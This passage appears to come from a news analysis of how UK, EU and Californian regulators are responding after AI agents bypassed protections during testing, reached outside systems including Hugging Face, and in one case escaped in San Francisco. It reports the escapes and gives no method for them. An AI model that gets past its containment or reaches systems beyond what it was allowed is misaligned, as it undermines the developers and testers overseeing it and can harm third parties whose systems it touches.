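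Regulators are now asking about safety failures. Stan reports that the ICO contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after agents bypassed protections and reached outside systems, including Hugging Face. The ICO's director of technology regulation said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO can act only if the agents handled personal data, so it could penalise a data breach but not poor containment in itself. The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic address the safety problem more directly, but by early December 2026 neither regulator had announced a change in how the companies test agents.

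A foreign regulator also has less leverage in these cases. Europe can delay a chatbot's launch, which gives a company that wants European customers a reason to negotiate. But an agent that escapes during testing in San Francisco may run on a model not yet offered in Europe. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack has a better chance of changing testing, because the state can seek an order against the company where its engineers work.
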